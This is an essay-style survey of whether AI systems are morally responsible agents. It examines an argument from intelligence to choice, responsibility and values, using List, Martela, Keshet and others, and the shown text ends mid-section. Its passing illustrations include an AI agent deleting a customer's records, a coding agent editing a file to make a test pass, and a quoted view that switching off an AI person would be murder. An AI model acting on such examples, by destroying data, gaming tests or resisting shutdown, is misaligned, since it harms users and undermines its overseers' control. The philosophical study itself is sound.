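# Are AI systems responsible agents? The argument from intelligence to choice, responsibility and values

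## What does the argument claim?

Moral responsibility is the standing of an agent whom others can fittingly praise, blame or ask for reasons. Adults of sound mind normally have it. Infants, storms and faulty brakes lack it, although all of them can do damage. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what gives adults this standing, and now that computer programs hold conversations and carry out work unattended, some philosophers ask whether a program could have it too. One argument for answering yes goes by three steps: what is intelligent can choose, what can choose is responsible, and what is responsible has values. (The phrase "responsible AI" is about something else. Companies and regulators use it for systems that somebody has built with care.)

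The systems in question are mostly language models and the agents that engineers build from them. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers set the adjustable numbers by training the network, first on a huge body of human writing and then in rounds that favour helpful or well-behaved answers. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and placed in a loop so that it can take a step, read the result and take another. In late 2026 the best agents write and test software, operate other programs and work on a task for hours with little supervision, though people still often step in on longer tasks. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have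 free will?*, points out that AI systems also make, or help to make, decisions about driving, diagnosis, investment, court cases and military targets.

Whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense depends on the definition. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) uses a definition from Christian List and Philip Pettit, in which an agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and acts to close the gap between them. A language model arguably fits this definition. Its weights and activations play the role of beliefs, the user's instruction and later training play the role of goals, and it acts by producing text. Dai accepts this but denies that the model is a moral agent, which suggests that the argument's difficulty is the step from agency to moral agency.

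### The premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The most capable AI systems are intelligent.
2. Whatever is intelligent can choose.
3. Whatever can choose is morally responsible for what it chooses.
4. Whatever is morally responsible has values.
5. Therefore the most capable AI systems are responsible agents with values, as humans are.

In premises 2 and 3, choosing means settling on one of several open courses of action because of one's own goals or reasons. A roulette wheel doesn't choose the number it lands on, because it has no goals. Values are standing commitments about what matters. An agent uses them to settle trade-offs and can also use them to criticise its own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't.

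Anyone who accepts the four premises has to accept all of the conclusion except the words "as humans are". The premises don't determine how responsible an AI system would be, or for how much, and List allows that agency, choice and control can each be richer in one system than in another. A reader could accept every premise and think that a present-day agent is responsible roughly as a nine-year-old is, for some things and up to a point. Responsibility follows from the first three premises alone. Premise 4, about values, adds a further property to the conclusion and gives critics another claim to dispute.

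Much depends on how demanding the definition of intelligence is. List defines artificial intelligence as the capacity of an artificial system to perform cognitive tasks, or to deal with its environment, in ways traditionally associated with human or animal intelligence. On that definition, premise 1 is easy to defend, but premise 2 needs an argument. Someone could instead define intelligence to include free choice, so that a system incapable of choice would not be intelligent, however well it solved problems. Premise 2 would then be true by definition, and the whole dispute would be about premise 1.

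The argument in this form is a reconstruction, and no author seems to have put all three steps together in this order. The closest published argument seems to be in *Raising good robots*, an essay by the philosopher Regina Rini (2017). Rini writes that sufficiently intelligent robots will operate free of human control and make genuine choices, and that once a robot can choose, there is a real question about whether it will choose morally. She recommends treating such machines as moral agents, much as people treat their adolescent children. In her view, people should argue with them, step in only to prevent obvious and immediate harm, and not reprogram them because their moral views look strange. But she requires that the machines be able to give intelligible reasons, meaning reasons that a listener can imagine someone finding morally motivating, even if the listener disagrees. A machine that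 made choices but could not offer such reasons would satisfy premise 3 without meeting Rini's condition.

Each step has its defenders. List supports something like the step from intelligence to choice. He argues that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its goals must also assume that it has options, and he counts agency, options and control together as free will. Moritz Schlick's 1930 view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, supports the step from choice to responsibility. Schlick thought that to ask who is responsible is only to ask where a reward or punishment should be applied to change future conduct. If he was right, a chooser needs only to respond to incentives to be responsible. Smith (2012) supports the step from responsibility to values in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, arguing that people are responsible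 for exactly those actions and attitudes that reflect their judgments about what is worth doing or caring about.

### "Enough for" and "needed for"

Each step in the argument links two things, and the link can run in either direction. The direction is easy to miss in ordinary speech, where "responsibility goes with choice" could mean that anything that makes choices is responsible, or that anything responsible makes choices.

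| Link | The former is enough for the latter | The former is needed for the latter |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and choice | Whatever is intelligent can choose | Whatever can choose is intelligent |
| Choice and responsibility | Whatever can choose is responsible | Whatever is responsible can choose |
| Responsibility and values | Whatever is responsible has values | Whatever has values is responsible |

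Only the claims in the "enough for" column allow an inference from intelligence to values. If a system has values, the "needed for" claims would show that it is responsible, can choose and is intelligent.

In *An AI as a person*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling distinguishes subjects, selves and persons. Subjects are individual things that one can say something about. Some subjects are selves, conscious beings aware of their own existence and of their difference from others. Some selves are persons, accountable agents who make choices on the basis of information and can be aware of what their actions do to others. Grayling describes the three categories as circles, each inside the one before, though he admits that companies are an exception because they are persons in a sense but not selves. The categories are easy to misread as stages that a machine might pass through, which shows how natural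 the confusion is. Apart from companies, every person is a self, so a proof that an AI system is a person would also show that it is a self, but a proof that it is a self would not settle whether it is a person.

The same problem affects premise 3, and there it matters more. Philosophers have widely accepted that responsibility requires choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they long took it for granted that responsibility requires free will, and argued mainly about what free will is. The best-known challenge came from Harry Frankfurt in 1969. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will tamper with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any reluctance. Jones performs the action for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. The example casts doubt on the idea that a responsible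 agent needs alternatives, but not on the idea that such an agent acts on its own reasons.

None of this helps the three-step argument, which needs the converse claim that where there is choice there is responsibility. That claim does not follow from "no responsibility without choice". List, who is friendly to the idea of free will in machines, rejects the inference. He calls free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and his example is the great apes. They plausibly act on goals, have options and control what they do, yet like other non-human animals they largely lack moral cognition, and he does not count them as morally responsible. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise holds that one can regard an artificial system as an intentional agent, a system acting toward goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, without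 attributing moral responsibility to it.

The phrase "moral agent" does not always imply responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that AI systems can be moral agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats this as a strong claim about moral responsibility, but in the passages that List quotes, Floridi and Sanders say that these agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Their argument therefore supports premise 3 less than the phrase "moral agent" suggests.

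### Kinds of responsibility

Premise 3 is about moral responsibility, but two other things are also called responsibility. One is causal responsibility, which means having brought about an outcome. A young child can be causally responsible for a fire without being the sort of agent who deserves blame for it. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect (the encyclopedia's example) is also causally responsible, though probably not to blame. We can say that an AI agent that deletes a customer's records is causally responsible for the loss without needing a philosophical argument.

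Legal responsibility is liability under the rules of some legal system. In an example from *Between Hammer and Terminator* (Sileno and Zurek, 2023), a company's employee may do the wrong and auditors may have had the task of preventing it, but the company itself, or sometimes its executives, is legally liable. Lawmakers can also extend liability to new kinds of entity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers sanctioning the AI system itself when a search for a responsible human or company may prove futile. A parliament could adopt that policy without taking a view on whether the system deserves blame. Such a law would therefore be poor evidence for premise 3, and showing that premise 3 is false would give only a weak reason to oppose it.

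The argument does not concern two other everyday senses of "responsibility". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both the responsibilities that come with a role, such as a night nurse's, and the virtue people praise when they call someone a responsible person.

Moral responsibility itself may come in several kinds. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes the three in his title.

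Attributability is the kind of responsibility in which an action or attitude expresses the agent's own character. Smith recounts Shoemaker's example of a serial killer's mother who cannot stop caring for her son, although she judges him a worthless human being. Her care reflects who she is, but in Shoemaker's view it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. The philosopher Gary Watson had already called such judgments of a person's excellences and faults "aretaic appraisal" in 1996.

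Answerability is the kind of responsibility in which it is appropriate for others to ask the agent for reasons. Smith describes someone who fears spiders while sincerely saying that they are not dangerous. Although it would make no sense to ask him to justify his height, it makes sense to tell him that he needs to reconsider, because his fear and his belief rest on judgments that cannot both be right.

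Accountability adds blame, sanctions and the duty to make repairs. A driver who runs a red light because she is late, and breaks a cyclist's leg, owes more than an explanation. (Sileno and Zurek call an agent "accountable" if it justifies an action and "liable" if it takes the blame for it, which is roughly answerability and accountability under other names.)

Smith replies that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability. On her view, accountability is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others, and attributability without answerability is not responsibility at all. Smith also doubts that the mother's care is beyond reasons. A woman who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel it, so the shared history partly justifies it. She admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement over such cases. If Shoemaker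 is right, an AI system with a stable character might be responsible only in the attributability sense, and the argument could succeed in part. Smith's account rules this out, since a system that cannot fittingly be asked for its reasons is not morally responsible for anything.

Being responsible also differs from being a moral patient, the philosophers' term for a being whose welfare matters morally. Grayling gives deer, salmon and chickens as examples of patients that are not agents, and Sileno and Zurek observe that people extend moral concern to children without treating them as moral agents. Grayling holds that all agents are also patients. This is less obvious for machines, because a system that chose and reasoned but felt nothing might have no welfare to protect. We therefore need further premises to infer from a system's responsibility that anyone owes it kindness, or from its suffering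 that anyone may blame it.

### What "has values" might mean

People who say that a responsible agent has values can have at least three claims in mind.

The descriptive claim is that an agent cannot be responsible unless it already has values. Smith's account comes close to making this true by definition, since it ties responsibility to evaluative judgments. Shoemaker disputes the account but traces the mother's care to her "deep self", so he too explains the attitude by something like values. Whether a single judgment or a stubborn attachment amounts to a standing commitment about what matters is another question. A critic can use the descriptive claim to argue that a system with no values is not responsible, and therefore that one of the earlier premises is wrong, without having to say which. But the critic cannot treat bad values as an absence of values. Grayling remarks that personhood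 has never guaranteed that a person will restrain his own interests for the sake of others, and he takes history to be largely a record of people who did not.

The design claim is that people ought to give responsible systems values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* asks which values developers should encode in AI, and who has the right to decide, given how much people disagree. Developers have already begun to do this. In a "constitution" for its model Claude, quoted by the Prindle Institute, the company Anthropic favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". If this is what premise 4 means, a system without values is not a counterexample, because people may not have given it values yet. But a duty for a system's makers does not follow from premises about what the system is, so the argument would need another premise.

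Another claim, the status claim, is that a system with values deserves human-like treatment. Rini comes close to it when she asks people not to tinker with the minds of machines that can explain their morals, and Grayling says that switching off an AI system that was a person would be a form of murder. The status claim is about moral concern, so the difficulty about patients and agents applies here too, and showing that a system is responsible is not enough to establish the claim.

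### How confident could one be?

A chain of likely steps can have an unlikely end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 0.95 confident that some AI system is intelligent. Given that, she is 0.7 confident that intelligence brings choice. Given both, she is 0.6 confident that choice brings responsibility, and given all three, 0.8 confident that responsibility brings values. Multiplying along the chain:

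- choice: 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665
- responsibility: 0.665 × 0.6 = 0.399, or about 0.40
- values: 0.399 × 0.8 = 0.319, or about 0.32

A reader can think every premise more likely than not and still end up only 0.40 confident that AI systems are responsible. Her confidence in each premise should assume that the earlier premises are true, because one piece of evidence, such as a system explaining its actions unusually well, might support several premises at once. Multiplying separate confidences as if the premises were independent would then give too low a result.

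Her confidence that the system is responsible should be at least 0.40, because that is how likely she thinks it is that all the premises up to that point are true, and if they are, the system is responsible. But the system may be responsible even if one of them is false. For example, responsibility may require moral understanding as well as choice, and this system may have both. If she gives responsibility a probability of 0.2 in the cases where some premise is false, her total confidence is 0.399 + 0.601 × 0.2, or about 0.52. Other arguments can also raise her confidence. Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, argues that corporations are morally responsible because they act from their own mechanisms for responding to reasons, and someone could make a parallel case for an AI system without mentioning intelligence.

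A sceptic who puts the chance that the system has values at 0.1 cannot consistently keep all the other numbers, because together they imply a lower bound of 0.32. If she changes only her confidence in the step from choice to responsibility, she must lower it to about 0.19 or less.

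## Does intelligence bring the capacity to choose?

Premise 2 holds that whatever is intelligent can choose, so its truth depends on what intelligence is. Many AI researchers take intelligence to be the ability to solve problems, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, start from that view. (Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan, and they updated their working paper in July 2026.) They describe agency in terms of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

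- representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours available to it
- having goals and using its resources to reach them
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring them
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

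Chai and Railton's account of agency includes selecting a behaviour, which is roughly what premise 2 calls choosing. Solving problems doesn't require it. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solves a very hard problem but takes no action beyond making predictions, and Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count such systems as agents. If solving hard problems is enough for intelligence, AlphaFold is intelligent but doesn't choose, so premise 2 isn't true of every intelligent system.

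Chai and Railton think that intelligence and agency are closely connected and evolved together. On their account, early organisms had to act to survive, each action tested an expectation about the world, and the feedback made their descendants better at solving problems. They see the same pattern in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its developers took human guidance away. This is evidence that agency helps to produce intelligence, but premise 2 is the claim that intelligence brings agency. At most, the history makes it likely that a very intelligent system will also be an agent.

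Other researchers define intelligence by the achievement of goals. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives an example of agency in the computer scientist's sense: a program scores the possible results of its actions and picks the action with the best score, such as turning a steering wheel to stay in lane. On this definition every intelligent system chooses, but only in the limited sense that it selects an action from a list. The definition doesn't settle whether the system could have selected a different one.

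The simplest way to fix premise 2 is to restrict it to systems that act toward goals. That excludes AlphaFold but keeps the AI agents that the three-step argument is about. The premise is then that acting toward goals gives a system real choice, which is close to a view Christian List has defended.

### List's three conditions

List uses "free will" for roughly what premise 2 calls choice. On his account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

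- Intentional agency: it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker doesn't. List holds machines to the same standard that courts and ordinary people apply to humans. A judge will hold a person to a contract without requiring that she can break the laws of nature or that she chose her own character. List doesn't require consciousness either, and he regards free will as only one of the requirements for moral responsibility.

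To find out whether a system is an intentional agent, List borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining and predicting something by asking what it believes and wants. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, so he treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. If we can't explain a system well without mentioning its goals, we have the same kind of reason to believe in those goals as physicists have to believe in gravity.

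Critics answer that a language model has no stable beliefs, since it may contradict itself when a user rewords a question. List replies with Levinstein and Herrmann's (2025) argument that a model trained only to predict text might still develop accurate internal representations of the world because they would help it predict, much as accurate beliefs about flights help a person get from Prague to Toronto. Whether a given model has developed them is largely an empirical question.

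List derives the second condition from the first. When political scientists explain a vote by a voter's goals, they assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them in the light of her preferences, and picked one on that basis. Without those options, her preferences would explain nothing. People also tend to ask why an agent did one thing rather than another, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, List (2024) makes the same claim about the formal theory of choice, which he thinks loses its intended meaning unless the decision-makers really could have chosen differently.

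A sceptic can accept all this and still object that a good explanation may assume something false. Engineers get good results by treating surfaces as frictionless, and economists may get good results by treating consumers as free. List replies that, unlike the frictionless surface, the assumption that people have options can't be removed. An engineer can put the friction back and get a better prediction, but a political scientist who took the options out could no longer explain voting. That seems right for people. For AI systems, it depends on whether we can explain their behaviour well without assuming options, and List thinks we sometimes can.

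List uses two counterfactuals to test for causal control. Suppose he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. The intention makes the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and if he would also have raised it, given the intention, in other similar circumstances. We can ask the same questions about a coding agent that edits a file because its goal is to make a test pass. Would it have left the file alone with a different goal? Would it still have made the edit, with the same goal, if the file had had a different name or the instruction had been worded differently? The agent fails the first test if it would edit the file whatever its goal, and the second if its behaviour changes with every irrelevant detail, because its goal then doesn't reliably produce the action.

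In these tests, engineers can restore an AI agent to the same starting point and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with a voter. The results would still not show that the goals are the agent's own in any deep sense. Chai and Railton point out that humans still set most of the end goals of AI agents, as a passenger sets a driverless taxi's destination, and leave the agents to choose only their sub-goals and plans. Such agents can still meet List's conditions, which don't depend on where goals come from.

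### Martela's two agents

In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied the three conditions to two agents (Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* carries the abstract of his article). The first, Voyager, plays the computer game Minecraft with the help of a language model. According to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, agents of this type repeatedly form a goal, make a plan, carry it out, look at the result and revise. Voyager also improves its play by running its own experiments and building a library of skills. The second agent, Spitenik, is Martela's fictional assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes it as having the cognitive function of today's unmanned aircraft.

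Martela argues that the best and only viable way to explain either agent is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Spitenik adds little evidence for this, because an invented drone has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. Voyager is a stronger case. Once running, it also sets itself tasks that nobody gave it, which helps answer the philosopher Sven Nyholm's 2018 objection that AI systems act only as part of a collaboration in which humans start and supervise the work. List replies that a system can have free will while it is active, even if it needs a prompt to wake it, just as a hibernating animal is an agent for only part of the year.

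"Only viable" still seems too strong. An engineer who knows Voyager's loop can explain when it will ask for a new goal and when it will store a skill, without mentioning beliefs or desires. The loop alone doesn't explain why Voyager looks for iron instead of gathering wood, but its goals do seem to help explain that. So only part of Voyager's behaviour supports the case that it is an agent.

Martela distinguishes "functional free will", which we have to assume in order to understand a system, from "physical free will", which would require intentions to alter the chain of physical causes. He credits the two agents only with the functional kind. List rejects the distinction because it suggests that functional free will is a lesser version of the real thing, whereas he thinks all free will, including that of humans, exists only at the level of agents. Martela goes further than List in concluding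 that some current systems already have functional free will, while List offers criteria but leaves open whether any system meets them. Martela also told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that if we must assume something makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour, it has free will. This is closer to Dennett's definition than to List's use of explanation as evidence, and it makes Martela's view more vulnerable to the objection that a better explanation might turn up later.

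### How a determined system can have options

Computers are designed to be deterministic, meaning that the exact state of the machine and its inputs fix what it does next, so it is hard to see how a computer could have alternatives. (Programs often use a random number to pick a language model's next piece of text, but List's argument doesn't rely on that.) List answers by distinguishing two levels of description. The lower level describes microstates, which specify the machine in complete physical detail. The higher level describes the states of the agent, such as wanting to reach Berlin by noon.

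Here is how determinism at the lower level can go with options at the higher one. Suppose that a travel agent program has to get a customer to Berlin and hasn't yet settled how. Two microstates, a1 and a2, are both ways for the hardware to be in that situation, and they differ only in details that make no difference to what the program believes or wants. The laws governing the hardware allow one future for each:

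- from a1 the machine goes to b, in which it books a train
- from a2 the machine goes to c, in which it books a flight

We can group a1 and a2 together as A, the state of wanting to get the customer to Berlin without having settled how. Both the train and the flight are possible from A, so there are two possible futures at the level of the agent, although nothing in the hardware has changed. LSE's 2015 summary of *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* explains that this requires two relations between the physical level and the agent level. One is supervenience, meaning there can be no difference in the agent without some physical difference, and the other is multiple realisability, meaning many physical states can amount to the same state of the agent.

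The example works only because a1 and a2 lead to different bookings. If both had led to b, A would also have had only one possible future. List's model therefore shows that determinism in the hardware doesn't rule out options for the agent, but whether a particular system has any has to be investigated.

A natural objection is that a machine in A is always in either a1 or a2, and if it is in a1 it will book the train. To say that it could have booked the flight then seems to mean only that it would have done so had its microstate been slightly different. In his 2014 article *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List rejects the reading on which an agent merely would have done otherwise under other conditions, and claims that the agent really could do otherwise. He argues that our best theories of human behaviour describe people by states like A, and that these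 theories treat A as the state that explains the action, rather than as an imprecise description of a1. On his view, what is possible for an agent is what is possible given that state.

Several philosophers doubt that this is enough. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions that he thinks List must accept, and concludes that physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the foundations of the problem of free will*, accept that List's model is consistent but deny that it satisfactorily reconciles free will with determinism. Sekatskaya (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, defends a modified version but openly admits that it is a form of compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be real. This is a partial retreat, because List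 hoped to keep the strong idea of alternatives that opponents of compatibilism insist on.

Determinism does limited damage to the three-step argument because the same reasoning applies to brains and chips. If List is right, a deterministic machine can have options. If he is wrong and the physical world is deterministic, humans lack options in the same sense, so determinism creates no difference between humans and AI systems that would undermine the conclusion that AI systems are responsible "as humans are". It counts against machines in particular only if human brains escape it in some way that matters.

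### Are options needed at all?

Some philosophers would say List is solving an unnecessary problem, because people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise. Frankfurt's Jones seems responsible although Black would never have let him do otherwise. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who refused to take back his criticism of the Catholic Church and allegedly said he could do no other. Dennett thinks Luther acted freely because he was the author of his act, whether or not he had an alternative.

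List replies that Luther did have an alternative. He could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, and he was not prepared to do that. "I can do no other" then expresses how firmly he rejected recanting. *Two intuitions about free will* (List and Rabinowicz 2014) pairs the idea that a free agent could have done otherwise with a second common idea, that a free agent must endorse what it does and so isn't acting freely if it takes one of several open actions merely by chance. On List's reading, Luther meets both demands, since he could have recanted and he endorsed standing firm.

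The reply is weaker against Frankfurt's example, which is designed to remove the alternative. Similarly, suppose a company filters its language model's output to block any answer explaining how to make a nerve agent. A user asks for such an answer, but the model declines on its own and the filter never acts. No such answer could have reached the user, yet the refusal seems to come from the model as much as it would have without the filter. Someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives can reply that the model could still have begun a forbidden answer, even if nobody would have read it. Philosophers call this the "flicker of freedom" reply, and they dispute whether so small an alternative could make someone responsible.

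If responsibility doesn't require options, the three-step argument becomes easier to defend. Its supporters could replace "can choose" with "acts on its own reasons" and set aside the question of determinism. They would then need to explain what makes reasons an agent's own. In his example, Frankfurt assumes that Jones's reasons are his own.

### The chess computer and the thermostat

List says we should attribute choice to a system only where doing so gives a clearly better explanation than doing without. He therefore denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will, though both can be described as choosing. We could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but we can also describe it as a simple mechanism. A chess computer considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, but we can describe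 it as a system with a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next. For very complex AI systems, he thinks explanations without agency may be practically infeasible, and then attributing choice would be warranted, as it is for people.

A strong chess program is a harder case than the thermostat, because a table of its rule would need a row for every possible position, far too many to write down. The practical way to state the rule is that the program plays the move it scores highest, and List concedes in a footnote that someone who has to mention the score may not have eliminated choice. By his own standard, then, the program seems to make choices, though only within a very narrow range. He could accept this conclusion, since he allows that free will comes in degrees, but he calls it counterintuitive.

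Another way to exclude the thermostat is to require adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a functional agent to be able to change its behaviour when its actions start to have different outcomes. A thermostat fails this test because, if somebody wires the heating backwards, it keeps cooling a cold room. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They see little in a motion-sensitive light switch and somewhat more in a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Both approaches have an advantage over List's because they judge a system by what it can do rather than by how hard it is for us to explain.

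That advantage matters if interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, succeeds. Suppose researchers can one day explain an AI agent's behaviour in practice from its internal mechanisms. If practical infeasibility justified attributing free will to the agent, that justification disappears, although the agent hasn't changed. Because List is a realist, he doesn't have to say that the agent has lost its free will. He can say that the evidence has changed, and perhaps that the earlier attribution was a mistake. But the standard still treats humans and machines unfairly. Chai and Railton observe that human minds are opaque too, and that researchers can probe networks in ways that they can't probe people. AI systems might fail List's test first merely because they are easier to examine.

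List has a better standard in his account of causal control, where he asks whether an action varies systematically with the agent's goals and beliefs, or only with finer physical details. Even if we had a complete account of the neurons in a voter's arm, her intention would still explain her vote, and the same holds for a network. If interpretability researchers found only a collection of separate habits, with nothing that works as a goal, that would count against agency. They might instead find internal states that represent facts and goals and steer behaviour accordingly. A mechanistic explanation that consisted of such states would itself be an explanation by beliefs and goals. List cites a small example of representation from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

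This also meets the requirement in *Interrogating artificial agency* that anyone judging whether a system is an agent look at both its architecture and its behaviour. Two chess programs could make identical moves, one by comparing options and the other by looking up stored answers. We couldn't learn from the moves alone that only one of them compares options.

### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. He held that deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately write into a machine. Choosing, in his view, comes from judgment, which draws on emotion and human experience and can compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. If he is right, premise 2 is ambiguous between the two, because intelligence brings the capacity to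 decide but the step to responsibility requires the capacity to choose.

The best reply begins from the fact that human judgment has a mechanical basis too. Dennett describes a person as made of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless processes in cells can produce judgment, the fact that a machine runs on calculation doesn't show that it lacks judgment. Also, while the programs of 1976 followed rules that somebody had written, today's networks learn most of their abilities from examples, and no programmer could write down how one will weigh a friend's feelings against the truth.

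This answers the claim that whatever computes can only decide, not choose, but it doesn't answer the more modest claim that choosing requires things to matter to the chooser, and that nothing matters to a program that scores options. Weizenbaum's supporters should probably rely on the second claim. It is an objection about values and feelings, and more intelligence wouldn't remove it.

### Must a chooser be alive?

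The biologists Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, think that only organisms choose. They call books, databases and algorithms intelligent but deny that any of these bears responsibility. Organisms, in their view, can also harness chance. The immune system produces random mutations and keeps the ones that work, and the Nobles see similar processes from the channels in cell membranes up to decisions in the brain. They think the resulting behaviour is neither fixed in advance nor random. They compare it to poker, where players respond to each other and nobody can work out the outcome, and contrast it with chess. They argue that adding a random number generator to an algorithm wouldn't be enough, because organisms constrain chance at many levels at once.

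Part of this argument seems to rest on unpredictability, but List gives a good reason to doubt that choice requires it. His friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant because he dislikes alcohol, but the order is still up to him. Chance alone doesn't create choice either, as the point about endorsement showed. Biologists also differ on this point. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* defines agency as requiring alternatives and an internal "will" produced by a non-random process.

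The Nobles could answer that their claim is about controlled chance, not pure chance or pure rule-following. But they would then need to show that controlled chance is the only route to choice, and not just the one evolution took. Poker is an awkward example for them, since programs have beaten leading professionals at it since 2017, partly by randomising their play. The Nobles also allow that a machine which reproduced the biological use of chance at every scale could become a responsible agent, so their objection is to present designs.

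A milder biological view is easier to defend. *The Embodied Hijack* distinguishes several forms of agency. It finds that conversational language models have the computational form, which is goal-directed problem-solving over representations, but lack the biological form, in which a system maintains itself and can be harmed. This leaves open which form choice requires. Under List's conditions, the computational form could be enough for choice if the system also has options and control.

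### Agency without intelligence

According to List, the philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that current AI systems show a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. If he is right, premise 1 is false or at least misleading, because what looks like intelligence is only successful action. Van Lier, by contrast, thinks that language models have some intelligence. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, she doubts that they are agents, because on her account things must be "up to" an agent. *Transforming Agency* (2024) also denies that language models are autonomous agents, but accepts that they count as agents if the mind is defined by its inputs, internal states and outputs.

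Van Lier's position is a more serious threat to the three-step argument than Floridi's. Intelligence without agency would be a counterexample to premise 2, and a much more relevant one than AlphaFold. Her doubt applies less strongly to an AI agent with tools and long tasks than to a bare language model, but tools alone don't mean that anything is up to the system. A defender of the argument could accept Floridi's view, drop premise 1, and start from the agency that he grants. They could still ask whether the agent has options and control over what it does, because List's three conditions don't include intelligence, and an agent could meet them without thinking in anything like a human way.

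## Does a language model make choices of its own?

Van Lier doubts that anything is up to a language model. Keshet, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), turns a similar doubt into an argument with numbered premises. Joseph Keshet is an engineer at the Technion in Israel, and he presented the paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In outline:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible.
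2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. So transformers are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which has little to do with intending. For example, the thought that there is a dog in the yard is about a dog, and the thinker is mistaken if there isn't one. The thought means this to the thinker whether or not anyone else interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic (or "original"). A thermometer's reading of 22°C seems to be about the air in the room, but only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned,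 but it hasn't made a mistake.

Keshet defends his first premise by comparing a deliberate liar with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the lie expresses a commitment, though a bad one. He defends the second with the example of promises. Someone who means to keep a promise understands that she has bound herself, can see when she has failed, and can afterwards admit or disown what she did. The third premise requires only that an agent act for reasons and own what it does, not that its choices be uncaused.

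The conclusion follows without the third premise. The second premise requires two capacities, so a transformer that lacked either one would not meet it. A defender of AI responsibility therefore has to show that models have both capacities or that responsibility doesn't require both.

Which step of the three-step argument Keshet's argument counts against depends on what we mean by choosing. If an agent chooses only when it acts on goals or reasons that it takes as its own, it counts against the step from intelligence to choice. If having goals of some sort is enough, a model may well choose, and Keshet's argument counts against the step from choice to responsibility.

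### The random draw

The "sampling" in Keshet's title is the last stage of producing text. The network gives each possible next piece a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Engineers can first divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. Suppose that a coding agent is about to write what it will do with an old file, and that only three words are possible:

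| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| move | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| delete | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

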